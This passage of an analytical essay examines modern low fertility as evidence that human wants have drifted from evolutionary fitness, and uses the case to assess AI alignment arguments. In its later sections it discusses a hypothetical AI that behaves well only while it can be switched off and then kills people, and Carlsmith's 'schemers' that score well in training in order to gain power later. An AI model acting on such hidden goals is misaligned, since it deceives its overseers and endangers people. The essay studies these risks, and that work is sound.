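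Rayo and Robson's model gives this prediction some support. In it, wanting only offspring is the best design for someone who knows s, and people now know a good deal about what food, disease and childbirth do to the body. As that knowledge improves, there is less for the likings to correct. But selection can act on the wish for descendants only if people differ in it for heritable reasons, and genes may not be able to produce large differences.

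Culture could supply such wants more easily than genes, since parents can teach a child to want a large family after she is born. Hanson expects genes and cultural habits that spread together to eventually favour each other's reproduction. That may take a very long time, because a belief can spread for many generations while reducing its carriers' fertility, as in the example of the travelling preachers.

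## Do small modern families show that human wants have come apart from fitness?

People's many wants may once have led them to behave roughly as if they wanted descendants, but modern families suggest that this is no longer true. In much of the world, people have too few children to replace themselves, although they are richer than their ancestors and hardly any of their children die young.

### The demographic transition

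As a country develops, its death rate usually falls before its birth rate does, a pattern demographers call the demographic transition. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* describes the fall in births as one from typically more than five children per mother to fewer than three. In most European countries, this fall lasted from the late nineteenth century until about 1970. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) note in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* that it had started in France by the beginning of the nineteenth century. In most of Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, fertility fell markedly between 1965 and 1985.

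Around 1970, European women also began to postpone motherhood. Until then they had typically had their first child by 25, but in countries such as Germany and Spain the usual age is now around 30. Over the same period, family size has often fallen below two children. Where few children die, a population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) reported that more than half of the world's population was already below this level.

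The decline has been uneven. In the United States, fertility fell from about 1880 until the mid-1930s, rose to a peak in the late 1950s, and was below replacement by the mid-1970s.

Part of the fall in births during the demographic transition may have left the number of surviving children unchanged. A couple who have six children and lose half of them end up with three, the same number as a couple who have three and lose none.

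Even an average of two surviving children per couple would not be strange in itself. When a population stays the same size, the average couple has about two children who live to have children of their own, and human numbers must have been nearly steady for most of prehistory. But our ancestors often lost children they were trying to raise, whereas most couples today could raise more children than they have.

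### Vining's challenge

In his 1986 article *Social versus Reproductive Success*, Daniel Vining called the conflict between the two the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the study of human social behaviour as a product of natural selection. In modern societies, the people with the most wealth and status often don't have the largest families. We would expect them to if people strive for wealth and status because these used to bring more surviving children.

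*Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* reports that, in small societies that live by foraging, herding or farming, researchers have often found that people with more food or possessions have more children, and that possessions matter particularly for men. But many other studies, especially in populations that depend on markets, have found no link or the opposite one. For example, *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* followed Chilean women who were past childbearing and had had 2.7 children on average, and found that women with a higher social position had had fewer children than those with a lower one.

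One reply is that success still helps men to have children. In Sweden, Goodman and colleagues found that men from better-off families had more children, mainly because men from poorer families were more often childless. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* used military conscripts' test scores and compared brothers, which removes most differences in upbringing. Men with the lowest scores had 0.58 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, while men with the highest scores had 0.14 more. Test scores aren't the same as status, but they affect schooling and pay. These results suggest that failure lowers the number of children a man has by more than great success raises it.

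Some theorists reply instead that the pursuit of status would still lead to more children without contraception. This may be true, but it supports only the idea that people have the motives that selection favoured. Theorists who make this reply accept that these motives no longer have the same effect on fitness.

A more ambitious reply is that small families increase fitness in the long run. Parents with few children can give each of them more education and money, and this advantage might grow over the generations until they have more descendants than parents who had larger families. Several theorists have built models in which this happens. According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, many early explanations of low fertility were theoretical accounts of this kind rather than studies of what people did.

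### Do fewer children now leave more descendants later?

For two children to produce more grandchildren than four, the two must have, on average, more than twice as many children each as the four. The ambitious reply therefore requires a large difference in family size, which researchers can look for in family records.

Kaplan's team interviewed 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, between 1990 and 1993, and gave 1,325 of them a longer interview about their families. In their 2002 paper, Kaplan and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of these men as evidence that modern fertility does not maximise fitness. Goodman and colleagues count that analysis among the studies in which children from smaller families did better in education or wealth but were no more likely to survive and had no more children themselves. The analysis covered only the men and their children, so it could not detect a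 benefit that appeared later. Kaplan and colleagues call the sample representative, but Goodman and colleagues say the researchers recruited whichever men they could find at service stations.

The Swedish study followed families for longer. Goodman and colleagues started with babies born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929 and traced 13,672 of them and all their registered biological descendants up to the end of 2009. They also knew the social position of the babies' parents and their number of children. Nearly all of the cohort's children and grandchildren had been born by 2009, but many great-grandchildren had not.

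Compared with people whose parents had seven or more children, people whose parents had only one or two scored a third of a standard deviation higher at school, had incomes a fifth of a standard deviation higher, and were much more likely to enter university. The benefits of a small family were largest in families that were already well off. They reached the parents' great-grandchildren but weakened along the way. The number of children the parents had explained 2.0% of the variation in their children's education but only 0.3% in their great-grandchildren's.

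It did not bring them more descendants. The table compares people from larger families with people whose parents had one or two children, adjusting for the parents' social position, the mother's age and other differences. The figures are in standard deviations.

| Children the parents had | Own children | Grandchildren | Estimated long-term fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | +0.02 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
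| 5–6 | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| 7 or more | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.12 |

The differences in the first column are too small to distinguish from zero. In the other columns, people from large families did slightly better. So parents with seven children could expect about three and a half times as many grandchildren as parents with two.

To estimate long-term fitness, Goodman and colleagues calculated how many more children each living descendant could expect to have, given their age, sex and how many they already had. They multiplied this number by the descendant's relatedness to the original cohort member and added up the results. For example, a grandchild expected to have 1.2 more children adds 0.25 × 1.2, or 0.3, to the total.

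This estimate rose in an almost straight line with the number of children a cohort member had, over the whole range. If medium-sized families were best in the long run, it would have risen and then fallen. Cohort members averaged 1.7 children, so most had far fewer than the number that would have given them the most descendants. The correlation between number of children and estimated fitness was 0.84. Part of this correlation is automatic, because people with no children have no descendants, but that doesn't explain why the estimate keeps rising among large families.

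Counting great-grandchildren alone would have been misleading. Well-off families had fewer of them by 2009, mostly because each generation had started having children later. In the first generation, for example, people from well-off families had their first child at an average age of 27.2, compared with 25.8 for everyone else. The two groups may have similar numbers of great-grandchildren once their families are complete.

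The study covers only the Uppsala area of Sweden, a country with a generous welfare state, and its fitness estimates assume that the birth and death rates of 2009 will continue. Wealth might also help a family's descendants survive a famine or an invasion, which the data may not show because Sweden stayed out of both world wars. A rare disaster can affect fitness more than many good years. But the advantage would have to last until the disaster, and in Uppsala most of it had gone within three generations. The evidence is strong that small families reduce fitness in conditions like Sweden's, and there is little evidence that later generations make up the loss.

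### Why people have fewer children than they could

Four explanations are common, and more than one may be right. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* separates explanations of how low fertility began from those of how it spread and why it lasts.

Contraception allows people to have small families, but it does not explain why they want them, since a couple who wanted as many children as possible would not use it. The simplest account, that selection gave people a desire for sex and contraception has separated sex from births, is therefore incomplete. Modern methods do help to lower fertility. Kaplan and colleagues point out that when birth control is reliable, few couples have more children than they planned, so those who have fewer are no longer balanced by those who have more. But fertility began to fall in France a century and a half before the contraceptive pill, and the American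 decline from 1880 to the 1930s also came before the pill.

Kaplan and colleagues think parents invest more in each child than would maximise their fitness. Their argument starts with foragers, whose wealth is nearly all food. A well-fed woman conceives more easily, so a family that produces more food tends to have more children without planning to. Parents who wanted their family to produce as much as possible would therefore have come close to maximising their fitness.

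Land, cattle and money broke this connection because people can accumulate them without having more children. Modern economies then made education more valuable. As death rates fell, each birth also became a larger commitment, since the child was more likely to live through the years when its parents would have to pay for it. The same parental feelings that once led a forager to feed a boy for years while he learned to hunt now lead parents to pay for a long education and have fewer children.

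Kaplan and colleagues explain the further fall below two children mainly by delay. Men and women spend years on their own education, then take longer to choose a partner, partly because divorce has become more likely. Some couples are then too old to have the two children they wanted. If so, very low fertility should be most common among educated people, and the number of children people want should have fallen less than the number they have. The gap between intended and actual family size in Europe and the United States fits this explanation, though it doesn't show that education caused the delay. Kaplan and colleagues also say they ran some of their analyses before forming the hypotheses, so those analyses aren't definitive tests.

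The Swedish results support the claim about investment. Children from small families were better educated and richer as a result of having fewer siblings, and the benefit was largest in families with money to spend. This may be because the state pays for every child's ordinary schooling, while parents have to divide what they spend on private lessons. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder add that as economies develop, parents get less help from relatives and working children. They also report that in developing countries, the best evidence of competition between siblings comes from richer and more urban areas.

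Concern for one's children can't explain why some people have no children. A more plausible explanation is that they pursue status, money or interesting work for its own sake. In the past, these usually helped people have children or keep their children alive, so people didn't need to evolve a tendency to stop once more success would bring no more descendants.

This conflict may be much older than modern economies. Kaplan and Lancaster (2003) think herders may have been the first people to have fewer descendants than they could have had, because a man could own a herd and leave it to his sons. Some herders seem to marry fewer wives than they could afford, so that each child inherits more and the family keeps its standing. Kaplan and Lancaster call the evidence suggestive. If they are right, people were giving up descendants for wealth and status thousands of years before contraceptive pills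 or university degrees existed.

Low fertility may also spread from person to person, as the travelling preachers' belief did even though it reduced the number of their own children. A young woman in a village of relatives hears from aunts and grandmothers who would like her to have a baby, while in a city she spends more time with friends and colleagues, who have less reason to encourage her. Researchers have found that the number of children a woman has is correlated with the behaviour of other women she knows, perhaps because they influence one another or because similar women become friends. Fertility fell across much of Asia, Latin America and the Middle East within twenty years, which also looks like the spread of an idea, but medicine and schooling were spreading at the same time.

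Norms best explain how small families could become common among people who gain little from them, but they don't explain why anyone wanted a small family before it was the norm. Of the four explanations, the rising cost of raising a successful child has the clearest evidence, though it must be combined with the others to explain why some people have no children.

### Did anything break?

Sotala, who argued that selection targets traits and not fitness, thinks modern families are not a break with the past. He distinguishes the desire for sex from the desire to have children and the desire to look after them. Sex alone was never enough to produce surviving descendants, because a newborn dies if nobody cares for it. He says people have always weighed children against other things they want.

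His main evidence is infanticide. He quotes a textbook, *The Anthropology of Childhood*, which says that the Ache killed about one child in five. Among the Tapirapé of central Brazil, a family could keep only three children. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, two anthropologists recorded 141 births, 54 of which ended in infanticide. Ayoreo women often had several brief affairs before settling with a partner, and often buried babies born before then. Many women today also wait for a suitable partner before raising a child, which is one reason Kaplan and colleagues give for modern delays in childbearing.

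According to the textbook, foragers want fewer children because a child is hard to carry and can't feed itself for many years, while farmers want more because children can work. Sotala combines this with Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is making modern people behave more like foragers again. On this view, people still decide how many children to have based on the same wants, but under different conditions. Contraception has mainly given them a way around the taboos against infanticide that farming societies developed.

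The figures give this only limited support. Bentley, Jasienska and Goldberg (1993) discuss a large comparison in which Campbell and Wood found no significant difference in average fertility between foragers, gardeners and farmers. Kaplan and Lancaster cite a later comparison of related cultures in which women had about 0.2 more births for every ten percentage points of additional dependence on agriculture. If that trend held from pure foraging to pure farming, the difference would be two births, which is smaller than the difference between foragers and modern Europeans. Ache women averaged 8.3 births, and even if they killed a fifth of their babies, they would have tried to raise between six and seven.

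One reader also objected that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception, because the mother has already gone through a dangerous and exhausting pregnancy. Sotala replied that he hadn't meant the two were equivalent. His point still holds, since foragers did sometimes decide not to raise a child they could have tried to raise. But contraception makes that decision far easier and lets people act on much weaker reasons.

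Leo Gao, who disagreed with Sotala about the moths, accepts that people still have more or less the wants that selection gave them. He says the argument for a mismatch assumes this. The same desires lead to fewer surviving descendants under modern conditions than they used to. Gao adds that people in the past also had feelings and taboos that worked against infanticide, and he bets that even foragers had enough children to replace themselves.

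In his answer, Sotala accepts that a want can persist after its original effects have changed, but he rejects the stronger claim that what people do now has nothing to do with what selection favoured. He grants that someone could see falling birth rates as a large change, but he gives more weight to how most people still want children and plan for them. Low birth rates are also recent, and he doesn't assume they will last.

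So Gao and Sotala agree about most of the facts. Human wants don't seem to have changed much, but the Swedish study shows that acting on them now leaves people far below the number of children that would be best for their fitness. It is harder to tell how close foragers came to that number. If a mother who had to walk long distances could save her older child by not raising a new baby, infanticide could have increased the number of her children who survived. Limiting births would then have increased fitness among foragers, though it doesn't in Sweden.

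The Ache evidence complicates this, because Ache births seem to have been further apart than was best for fitness. Kaplan and Lancaster warn that differences in women's health may hide the harm of short intervals, much as differences in wealth can hide the harm of large families. In the Gambia, for example, women with more haemoglobin after a birth had their next child sooner, and more of their children survived. If the Ache result is nevertheless correct, human wants never matched fitness perfectly, and modern conditions have made the mismatch much larger.

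### Will selection raise fertility again?

People who have more children contribute more to the next generation, so one might expect fertility to recover. This requires children to resemble their parents, at least to some extent, in whatever made the parents' families large.

Suppose 5% of women strongly want children and leave 1.4 daughters each on average, while the rest leave 0.8. The average is then 0.83, and the population shrinks. Some daughters of the first group take after their mothers, while the others, like all daughters of the second group, have small families. The long-run result depends on how many of the first group's daughters take after their mothers.

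| Daughters who take after their mothers | Women who strongly want children, in the long run | Average daughters per woman, in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.40 |
| 80% | 53% | 1.12 |
| 65% | 18% | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.80 |

If all the daughters of women who want large families want them too, the population falls by about 42% over four or five generations, then recovers and passes its original size in the ninth. If only 65% do, average fertility rises but the population keeps shrinking. If half do, the extra daughters born to these women don't make up for those who don't share the wish, and women who want large families eventually disappear. The results are the same whether daughters inherit the wish through genes or learn it at home.

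In the Uppsala cohort, people from the largest families had hardly more children than people from the smallest. This suggests that growing up in a large family was not enough to make them want one. The comparison doesn't measure heritability, because it adjusts for social position and other things that run in families, and Goodman and colleagues had no genetic data.

Inherited differences in how much people want children may matter more in future. Selection could do little to strengthen the wish for children when people who enjoyed sex usually had babies whether they wanted them or not. Now that women who don't want children can avoid having them, selection for wanting them may have become strong.

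This pressure would take many generations to have a large effect, and culture changes much faster. American fertility rose from its low point in the 1930s to the peak of the baby boom in less than one generation, then fell below replacement within another twenty years. Genetic change can't have caused the rise or the fall. New customs, wages or contraceptives can also change which inherited traits lead to large families, so selection may favour one trait for a few decades and then another. Hanson's prediction that our descendants will simply value having more descendants depends on selection pushing in the same direction for a very long time.

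Selection would also favour any heritable trait that led to more births, not only a wish for children. Such traits could include a tendency to marry early or to be careless with contraception. Goodman and colleagues note that studies of both traditional and modern populations consistently find selection for having a first child earlier. They also cite a study of American women that found selection for lower cholesterol and blood pressure. If fertility does rise again, people may start their families sooner but want much the same things as they do now.

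## What does the human case show about how a trained AI might turn out?

People's wants have hardly changed, but their families are now far smaller than would be best for their fitness. So a species can do well by some standard for thousands of generations without aiming at it. Some AI researchers take this as a warning. Developers of a modern AI system choose a training objective, a numerical score for how well the system does, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the system to raise that score. Nobody writes out the system's behaviour line by line or directly chooses what it will aim at, if it comes to aim at anything.

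### From an analogy to a book's thesis

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, although the person who designed it was. A training algorithm is an optimiser too, since it searches for settings that do well on the training objective. Sometimes the system it finds will itself search through plans, and will then have an objective of its own. Inner alignment means that this objective matches the training objective. (Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what the developers want.)

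Suppose developers train an AI to reach doors in mazes, and every door in training happens to be red. An AI that aims at doors and an AI that aims at red things will get the same score. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the first will go to a door and the second to a red object. The second AI still finds its way as well as before, but it no longer does what the developers wanted.

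Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution as an example from outside computing. To a first approximation, evolution selected organisms for inclusive fitness, and it produced brains that search for plans. People's plans rarely have anything to do with allele frequencies, so people can do very badly by the standard that shaped them, for instance by deciding not to have children. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and say they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny, but their main case rests on other arguments.

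Other writers have relied more heavily on the human case. Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, quotes and disputes a passage by Nate Soares. Soares wrote that our ape ancestors ate and mated without knowing that this helped their fitness. When their descendants became able to understand the connection, they still didn't do these things for the sake of fitness, and they invented condoms. Soares expects something similar from AI. In what he calls a sharp left turn, its abilities will suddenly carry over to many new situations but its good behaviour will not.

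The argument reached a wide audience in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares, its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think that by default we will lose control of any superhuman AI we build. In a review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Robin Hanson paraphrases them as arguing that we can infer little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from how it evolved or what data people trained it on. Nobody could easily have foreseen that humans would like ice cream and sucralose, or use contraception. On this argument, we are equally unable to predict what today's AIs will lead to once they are powerful enough to kill us.

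On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a liking for sweet and fatty foods once led people to eat healthily, but then they invented Oreos and Doritos. As technology improved, a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them became a large one. He summed up the lesson as "You don't get what you train for." Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, quotes part of the book's thesis, which covers any group anywhere that builds a superintelligence with methods remotely like today's.

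### The premises and the biological evidence

The argument has four premises:

- Natural selection optimised humans for inclusive fitness.
- The people it produced make plans, but those plans serve other aims.
- These aims used to lead to high fitness, but do so much less now that human intelligence has changed the conditions.
- Training an AI is enough like natural selection for the same thing to happen.

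The claim that selection optimised humans for fitness is true only as shorthand, since selection doesn't reliably maximise fitness and the traits it favours change with conditions. Kaj Sotala therefore thinks the argument starts from a mistake, because humans had no single objective to depart from. But the argument needs only that, over a very long time, alleles tended to spread if they helped their carriers and their carriers' relatives to leave surviving offspring, and nothing in the biology contradicts that.

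The best-supported claim is that people's plans serve aims other than fitness. Almost nobody wants a larger share of the next generation's alleles, and sperm banks have to pay donors. A good explanation is that a genome can adjust a liking for sweetness far more easily than it can build in a desire for something no sense organ detects. But this explanation also makes it less clear that the same would happen to a system that forms its desires in some other way.

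The evidence also supports the claim that old aims now lead to much lower fitness than people could achieve, but the match between those aims and fitness was probably imperfect much earlier than is usually claimed. Yudkowsky has written that the link with fitness survived farming, and that a much later burst of technology, including contraception, broke it. But French fertility began to fall long before the pill, and herders and perhaps even foragers already had fewer descendants than they could have had.

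The comparison with AI training needs separate evidence, which the next section discusses. Even if the comparison holds, it may support weaker conclusions but not stronger ones.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Humans show that an agent's goals can differ from the standard it was selected by, and one clear example is enough to establish this weak conclusion. The strong conclusion is that the goals will differ disastrously once the agent is capable enough.

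A commenter on Cannell's essay wrote that nearly everyone agrees an AI may or may not want what its training rewarded, and that the dispute is about how likely it is to fail catastrophically if developers take no special precautions. The commenter guessed that Soares would put this probability at over 90%, and gave their own estimate of about 50% for the kind of AI they expected, but didn't think human evolution was useful evidence for any particular figure.

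*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, makes a similar distinction. A pessimist says that evolution refutes the idea that a system trained on a reward will pursue that reward. The optimist agrees that the idea is stupid, but denies that the outcome was unpredictable. She says that aliens who had watched our ancestors could have worked out that civilised humans would care about sex, sugar and fun instead of allele frequencies. The pessimist replies that sensible aliens could also predict what today's language models will care about, and that the models won't care about helping us.

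The optimist has a point that wants can be predicted, since anyone who knew that foragers loved honey could have guessed that their descendants would like ice cream. The consequences of those wants were harder to foresee. Researchers know a great deal about what people want, but they still disagree about why fertility has fallen below two children per woman.

Sotala accepts the weak conclusion that an AI which does what we want in one setting may stop doing so if the setting changes enough. He rejects the claim that the human case gives us strong reason to expect an AI's behaviour to become practically unrecognisable. Leo Gao replies that the weak conclusion is all anyone needs, since such a change is enough to produce a very sharp left turn.

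Gao's reason is that some drives determine behaviour much less closely than others. A drive to breathe or blink is hardly different from the behaviour itself. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death leave nearly everything to the person's own reasoning, so they can lead to completely new behaviour when the facts change. For most of history nobody could have eradicated a disease. Then people learned to make vaccines and organise campaigns across the world, and they eradicated smallpox. The drives behind this were old, though an observer might think that humans had suddenly acquired a drive to eradicate diseases.

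He imagines an AI whose only goal is to make tiny metallic squiggles. While people can switch it off, it makes them happy, because that lets it keep making squiggles. Once they can't switch it off, it kills them and uses everything for squiggles. Its behaviour changes completely even though its goal is the same.

Sotala answers that new behaviour needn't mean anything of value has been lost. If we told people in the distant past about a powerful magic that destroyed a disease for ever, they might wonder why we had shared it with other tribes, but they would understand why we wanted it and might even cheer. A warrior who admired killing in battle would probably find modern life contemptible, but Sotala thinks he could learn to get respect and affection in other ways. If an AI's values carried over to new conditions as human values have, we would mostly be happy with the result.

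The eradication of smallpox supports both Sotala and Gao, because it served wants that our ancestors had but did little to raise the share of the eradicators' own alleles. Sotala finds little change between what people used to want and what they want now, while Gao finds a large difference between what selection used to favour and what people now bring about. The continuity Sotala describes is good news if training has given an AI the wants its developers intended, but it is the problem if training has produced the squiggle-maker.

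Sotala goes further and suggests that training an AI to care about human values is more like selecting humans to care about their offspring, which most of them still do. The blogger dynomight offers some support for this in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*. Selection favoured avoiding rotten smells only when that helped people to reproduce, yet it still gave us a strong and lasting dislike of them. A process that selected directly for the dislike should have done at least as well.

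dynomight considers only motives that plausibly helped our ancestors to reproduce, and scores how strongly people still pursue each one compared with the past. This excludes motives such as watching short videos on a phone, which modern people do for hours but which it would be silly to count as something evolution succeeded in making them want. Status gets 10 out of 10, food and warmth 9.5, parenting 7 and friendship 6, and the average over seven motives is 8.2. dynomight says the numbers are made up, but they fit the evidence from modern families, where people mostly still have the old wants without the descendants those wants used to produce.

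### An AI that valued goodness as people value fitness

People love their children, which is at least close to caring about fitness, so someone might hope that an AI with strange goals would also care about friendship, art and human happiness. Soares claims that if an AI valued goodness only in the way that humans value fitness, the future would not be particularly good, and he calls that outcome a catastrophe.

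He argues that two goals which coincide in ordinary conditions can diverge at the extremes, and that a powerful optimiser looks for extremes. Suppose an AI's main goal is some strange thing, Y. During training, its best option produces 5 units of Y and 5 units of human welfare. Later it finds two better options. One gives 100 units of Y and no welfare, and the other gives 80 of each. If Y is its only goal, it takes the first, and welfare falls from 5 to 0 even though its goals have not changed.

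If the AI also cares a little about welfare, its choice depends on how much. It will choose the second option if it values a unit of welfare more than a quarter as much as a unit of Y, and people will then be far better off than they were during training. But if the second option gives only 40 units of each, the AI will choose it only if it values welfare more than one and a half times as much as Y. So a small concern for people may be enough when helping them means giving up only a little Y, but not when it means giving up a lot.

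How bad Soares's imagined future would be also depends on what we mean by valuing fitness. People give almost no weight to the share of their alleles, and an AI that gave as little weight to goodness would always take the first option. But people care a lot about having children, up to two or three. An AI that valued humans in that way might look after a few of them extremely well and not want any more. That would be a tiny part of what the future could have held, but it would not be extinction.

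Alex Turner, commenting on the essay, thinks the argument from extremes proves too much. He imagines a copy of himself who also values coffee at $40 a month. If any mismatch in values becomes a disaster when one party optimises hard, he and the copy are dangerous to each other, which seems absurd. This is a good objection to the idea that every small difference grows without limit. But Turner and his copy share nearly all their values, whereas the AI Soares describes has mostly alien goals with some goodness mixed in.

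Soares adds that human values are more complicated and fragile than fitness, and so harder to pass on to an AI. Turner replies that a thing's complexity depends on what is learning it. Humans ended up with human values, so those values form easily in at least one kind of mind.

Soares also rejects a more hopeful view, that pressures similar to those that gave people fairness, honesty and a readiness to cooperate could give an AI the same traits. On this view, an AI would have limited computing power and would have to break its goals into smaller ones that might resemble ours. It would also live among others who treated it better if they could trust it. Soares calls this wishful thinking that misunderstands where human niceness comes from, but he puts off explaining why.

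*The Standard Analogy* ends with its two characters disagreeing about much the same thing. The pessimist compares current methods to recovering Shakespeare's lost plays by training a simple text generator on the surviving ones. The optimist asks how much it would matter if a plausible reconstruction weren't exactly right. Human evolution can't settle this, because nothing in the history of fitness clearly corresponds to a future that is nearly right for us.

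### Are humans a success by evolution's measure?

Cannell draws the opposite lesson from human evolution. He measures success roughly by the number of copies of the genes that define a species. He says that if a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. (There are about eight billion people and, at most, a few hundred thousand members of most other great ape species.) He thinks Soares is making an engineer's mistake by criticising a detail of a design when only the score matters.

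Cannell argues that real failure would have been a species that became too intelligent to reproduce and died out. If that were common, we might expect to find the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or ancient elephants. We don't, and humans have multiplied enormously. He concludes that if AI went the way human evolution did, an imperfectly aligned system would serve our values far beyond what we can achieve now.

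The most direct objection, from a commenter called TekhneMakre, is that selection favours alleles that become more common relative to others in the same population, not large numbers as such. TekhneMakre imagines an allele that helps its carriers but makes everyone reproduce a little less for every copy in the population. Suppose people without it leave 1.2 − 0.5p surviving offspring, where p is the proportion who have it, and carriers always leave 0.1 more. While the allele is rare, the population grows by about 20% a generation. The carriers' advantage eventually spreads the allele to everyone, and the population then shrinks by 20% a generation. Selection has therefore produced an outcome that counts as a failure by Cannell's measure.

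Cannell replies that species compete too. An allele that ruins its species will disappear with it, and organisms have many defences against genes that spread at the body's expense. He thinks the species is the right unit to judge, because many individuals will always fail to reproduce and selection works through those failures.

He is right that selection can act on species, since species differ in how long they last and how many new species they give rise to. But TekhneMakre answers that nearly all the selection that built human minds took place within populations. A search can produce an extreme result that it wasn't searching for. The human population has grown about tenfold since the mid-eighteenth century, far too recently for the growth to have shaped our basic motives. And if every allele had multiplied tenfold, none would have gained a larger share of the gene pool.

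The lack of ruins from other civilisations is also weak evidence. As one commenter pointed out, it could mean either that intelligent species rarely lose interest in reproducing or that there have hardly been any intelligent species. We know of only one civilisation, our own, and nobody would be discussing it if it had not survived. Cannell grants that this biases what we can observe about ourselves, which is why he relies on the missing ruins instead.

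So humans are not a success by the measure that selection responds to. But Cannell has shown that a mind can fail to aim at fitness without its species dying out. dynomight finds both readings tempting. People's lack of interest in donating sperm or eggs looks like an enormous failure. Yet people could have stopped having babies once they invented birth control, and instead some go through difficult fertility treatment to have them. The human result is far from both the best possible result and zero, and we can't infer from it how far an AI would be from either.

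Human lineages recover when some members stop wanting children, because others still have them and any heritable difference between the two groups affects the next generation. Cannell relies on this when he says that alleles for consciously wanting descendants would spread if everything else failed. A single AI that had taken control of the world would have no rivals to replace it.

### If selection had continued for much longer

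The only reason humans don't aim at fitness may be that selection has had too little time since they became able to understand it. We can test this idea by imagining what the survivors would want after another million years of selection among people who knew how heredity worked.

Some might value fitness itself. They would want their alleles to become more common and would use whatever method worked best, including sperm banks, helping a sister or something not yet invented. Others might want a great many children, much as people now want two. A third group might not value descendants for their own sake. For example, a woman who wanted her religion to rule the world in a thousand years might have ten children because she expected them to continue working toward that.

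Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes similar possibilities for AI. Some AIs might want a high score in training for its own sake. Others, which he calls schemers, might seek it in order to gain power later. Still others might do well in training without aiming at the score. His main reason to worry about schemers is that very many different goals would give an AI a motive to score well, if doing so helped it to gain power. Similarly, a person could have ten children in order to conquer a continent or to fill the world with temples. Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human AI that has goals, understands its situation and was trained with ordinary methods.

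Evolution would probably produce people who wanted many children before it produced people who wanted fitness itself, because mutations can more easily strengthen an existing want than create a new one for an abstract quantity. *Deprecated*, a reply to Soares, argues that some people already maximise fitness, since they choose partners for their health and give up careers that would leave no room for a family. It predicts that such people will soon be the majority. But we would expect the same choices from anyone who badly wants children. To show that people value fitness itself, we would need to see them eager to donate sperm.

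People who valued fitness itself might take over later, if conditions kept changing and they adapted faster. If they had only 2% more surviving children than those who just wanted a large family, and their children took after them, their numbers relative to the others would double every 35 generations. But they would have to do more reasoning, which takes time and can go wrong. Carlsmith makes a similar point about schemers, which may score worse because they have to work out why a high score will help them and look for chances to act.

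The woman with the religious plan also needs her children to inherit or learn her goal, or at least some goal that gives them a reason to have large families. If half of them lose interest in the religion and have two children each, her way of thinking may not last even though she has many descendants.

As long as having many children is the best way to increase fitness, all three kinds of people might have ten, and selection would barely favour one kind over another. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes the same point about AI systems, which can have quite different motivations and still all behave in ways that training favours. Its *Fitness-Seekers* adds that even an AI that was trying to do well in training need not want reward in particular, because similar motives are about as plausible.

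Selection over a much longer period would therefore bring people's behaviour closer to what is best for fitness, but it wouldn't necessarily make fitness their aim. Suppose that, after the million years, a world government limited every couple to two children. People who valued fitness would look for loopholes, perhaps by paying for their nieces to emigrate, and people who loved large families would be miserable. The woman who wanted her religion to rule might not mind if her religion controlled the government.

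## Is training an AI enough like natural selection for the comparison to hold?

Even after a million more years of selection, people who all had large families might still want different things. Training could leave an AI's aims just as undetermined, but we can't infer this from the human case, because training and selection change different things.

### Genomes and weights

Natural selection changes how common alleles are, but it never directly adjusts the connections between brain cells. A girl's alleles affect how her brain grows and what she finds rewarding, such as sweet food or company. She then spends years learning how to get these things, and the learning changes the connections in her brain. Those connections disappear when she dies. Her children have to form their own, and they keep only the part of her learning that she or other people teach them.

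Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output using numbers called weights. The usual training method, gradient descent, changes these numbers directly. For each weight w, it calculates how the network's error would change if w were slightly larger, and then moves w a little in the direction that reduces the error:

new w = w − η × (change in error per unit increase in w)

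where η is a small step size. Take a network with a single weight, which multiplies the input. If the weight is 2, the input is 3 and the right answer is 9, the network answers 6. The squared error is 9, and it falls at a rate of 18 per unit increase in the weight. With a step size of 0.01, the weight rises to 2.18, the answer becomes 6.54 and the squared error drops to about 6.1. A large network has billions of weights, and gradient descent can adjust all of them at every step.

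Developers of a language model usually begin with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. Later they use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a question or carries out a task, a person or a program scores the result, and the algorithm makes whatever led to high scores more likely.

This order removes one obstacle that selection faced. A genome can hardly attach a desire to a concept that the brain will form only years later. By the time reinforcement learning starts, a language model can already write sensibly about honesty or human welfare, and training can change the weights that make this possible. Training can therefore produce an AI that cares about an abstract goal more easily than selection could produce a person who cares about fitness. But a model can have a concept without pursuing it, just as biologists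 understand fitness but rarely pursue it.

### Why did human abilities grow so quickly?

Soares expects AI's abilities to grow suddenly as part of a "sharp left turn". Human abilities also grew suddenly. People went from stone tools to Moon landings too quickly for genetic change to explain much of the progress. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that this happened for reasons specific to evolution.

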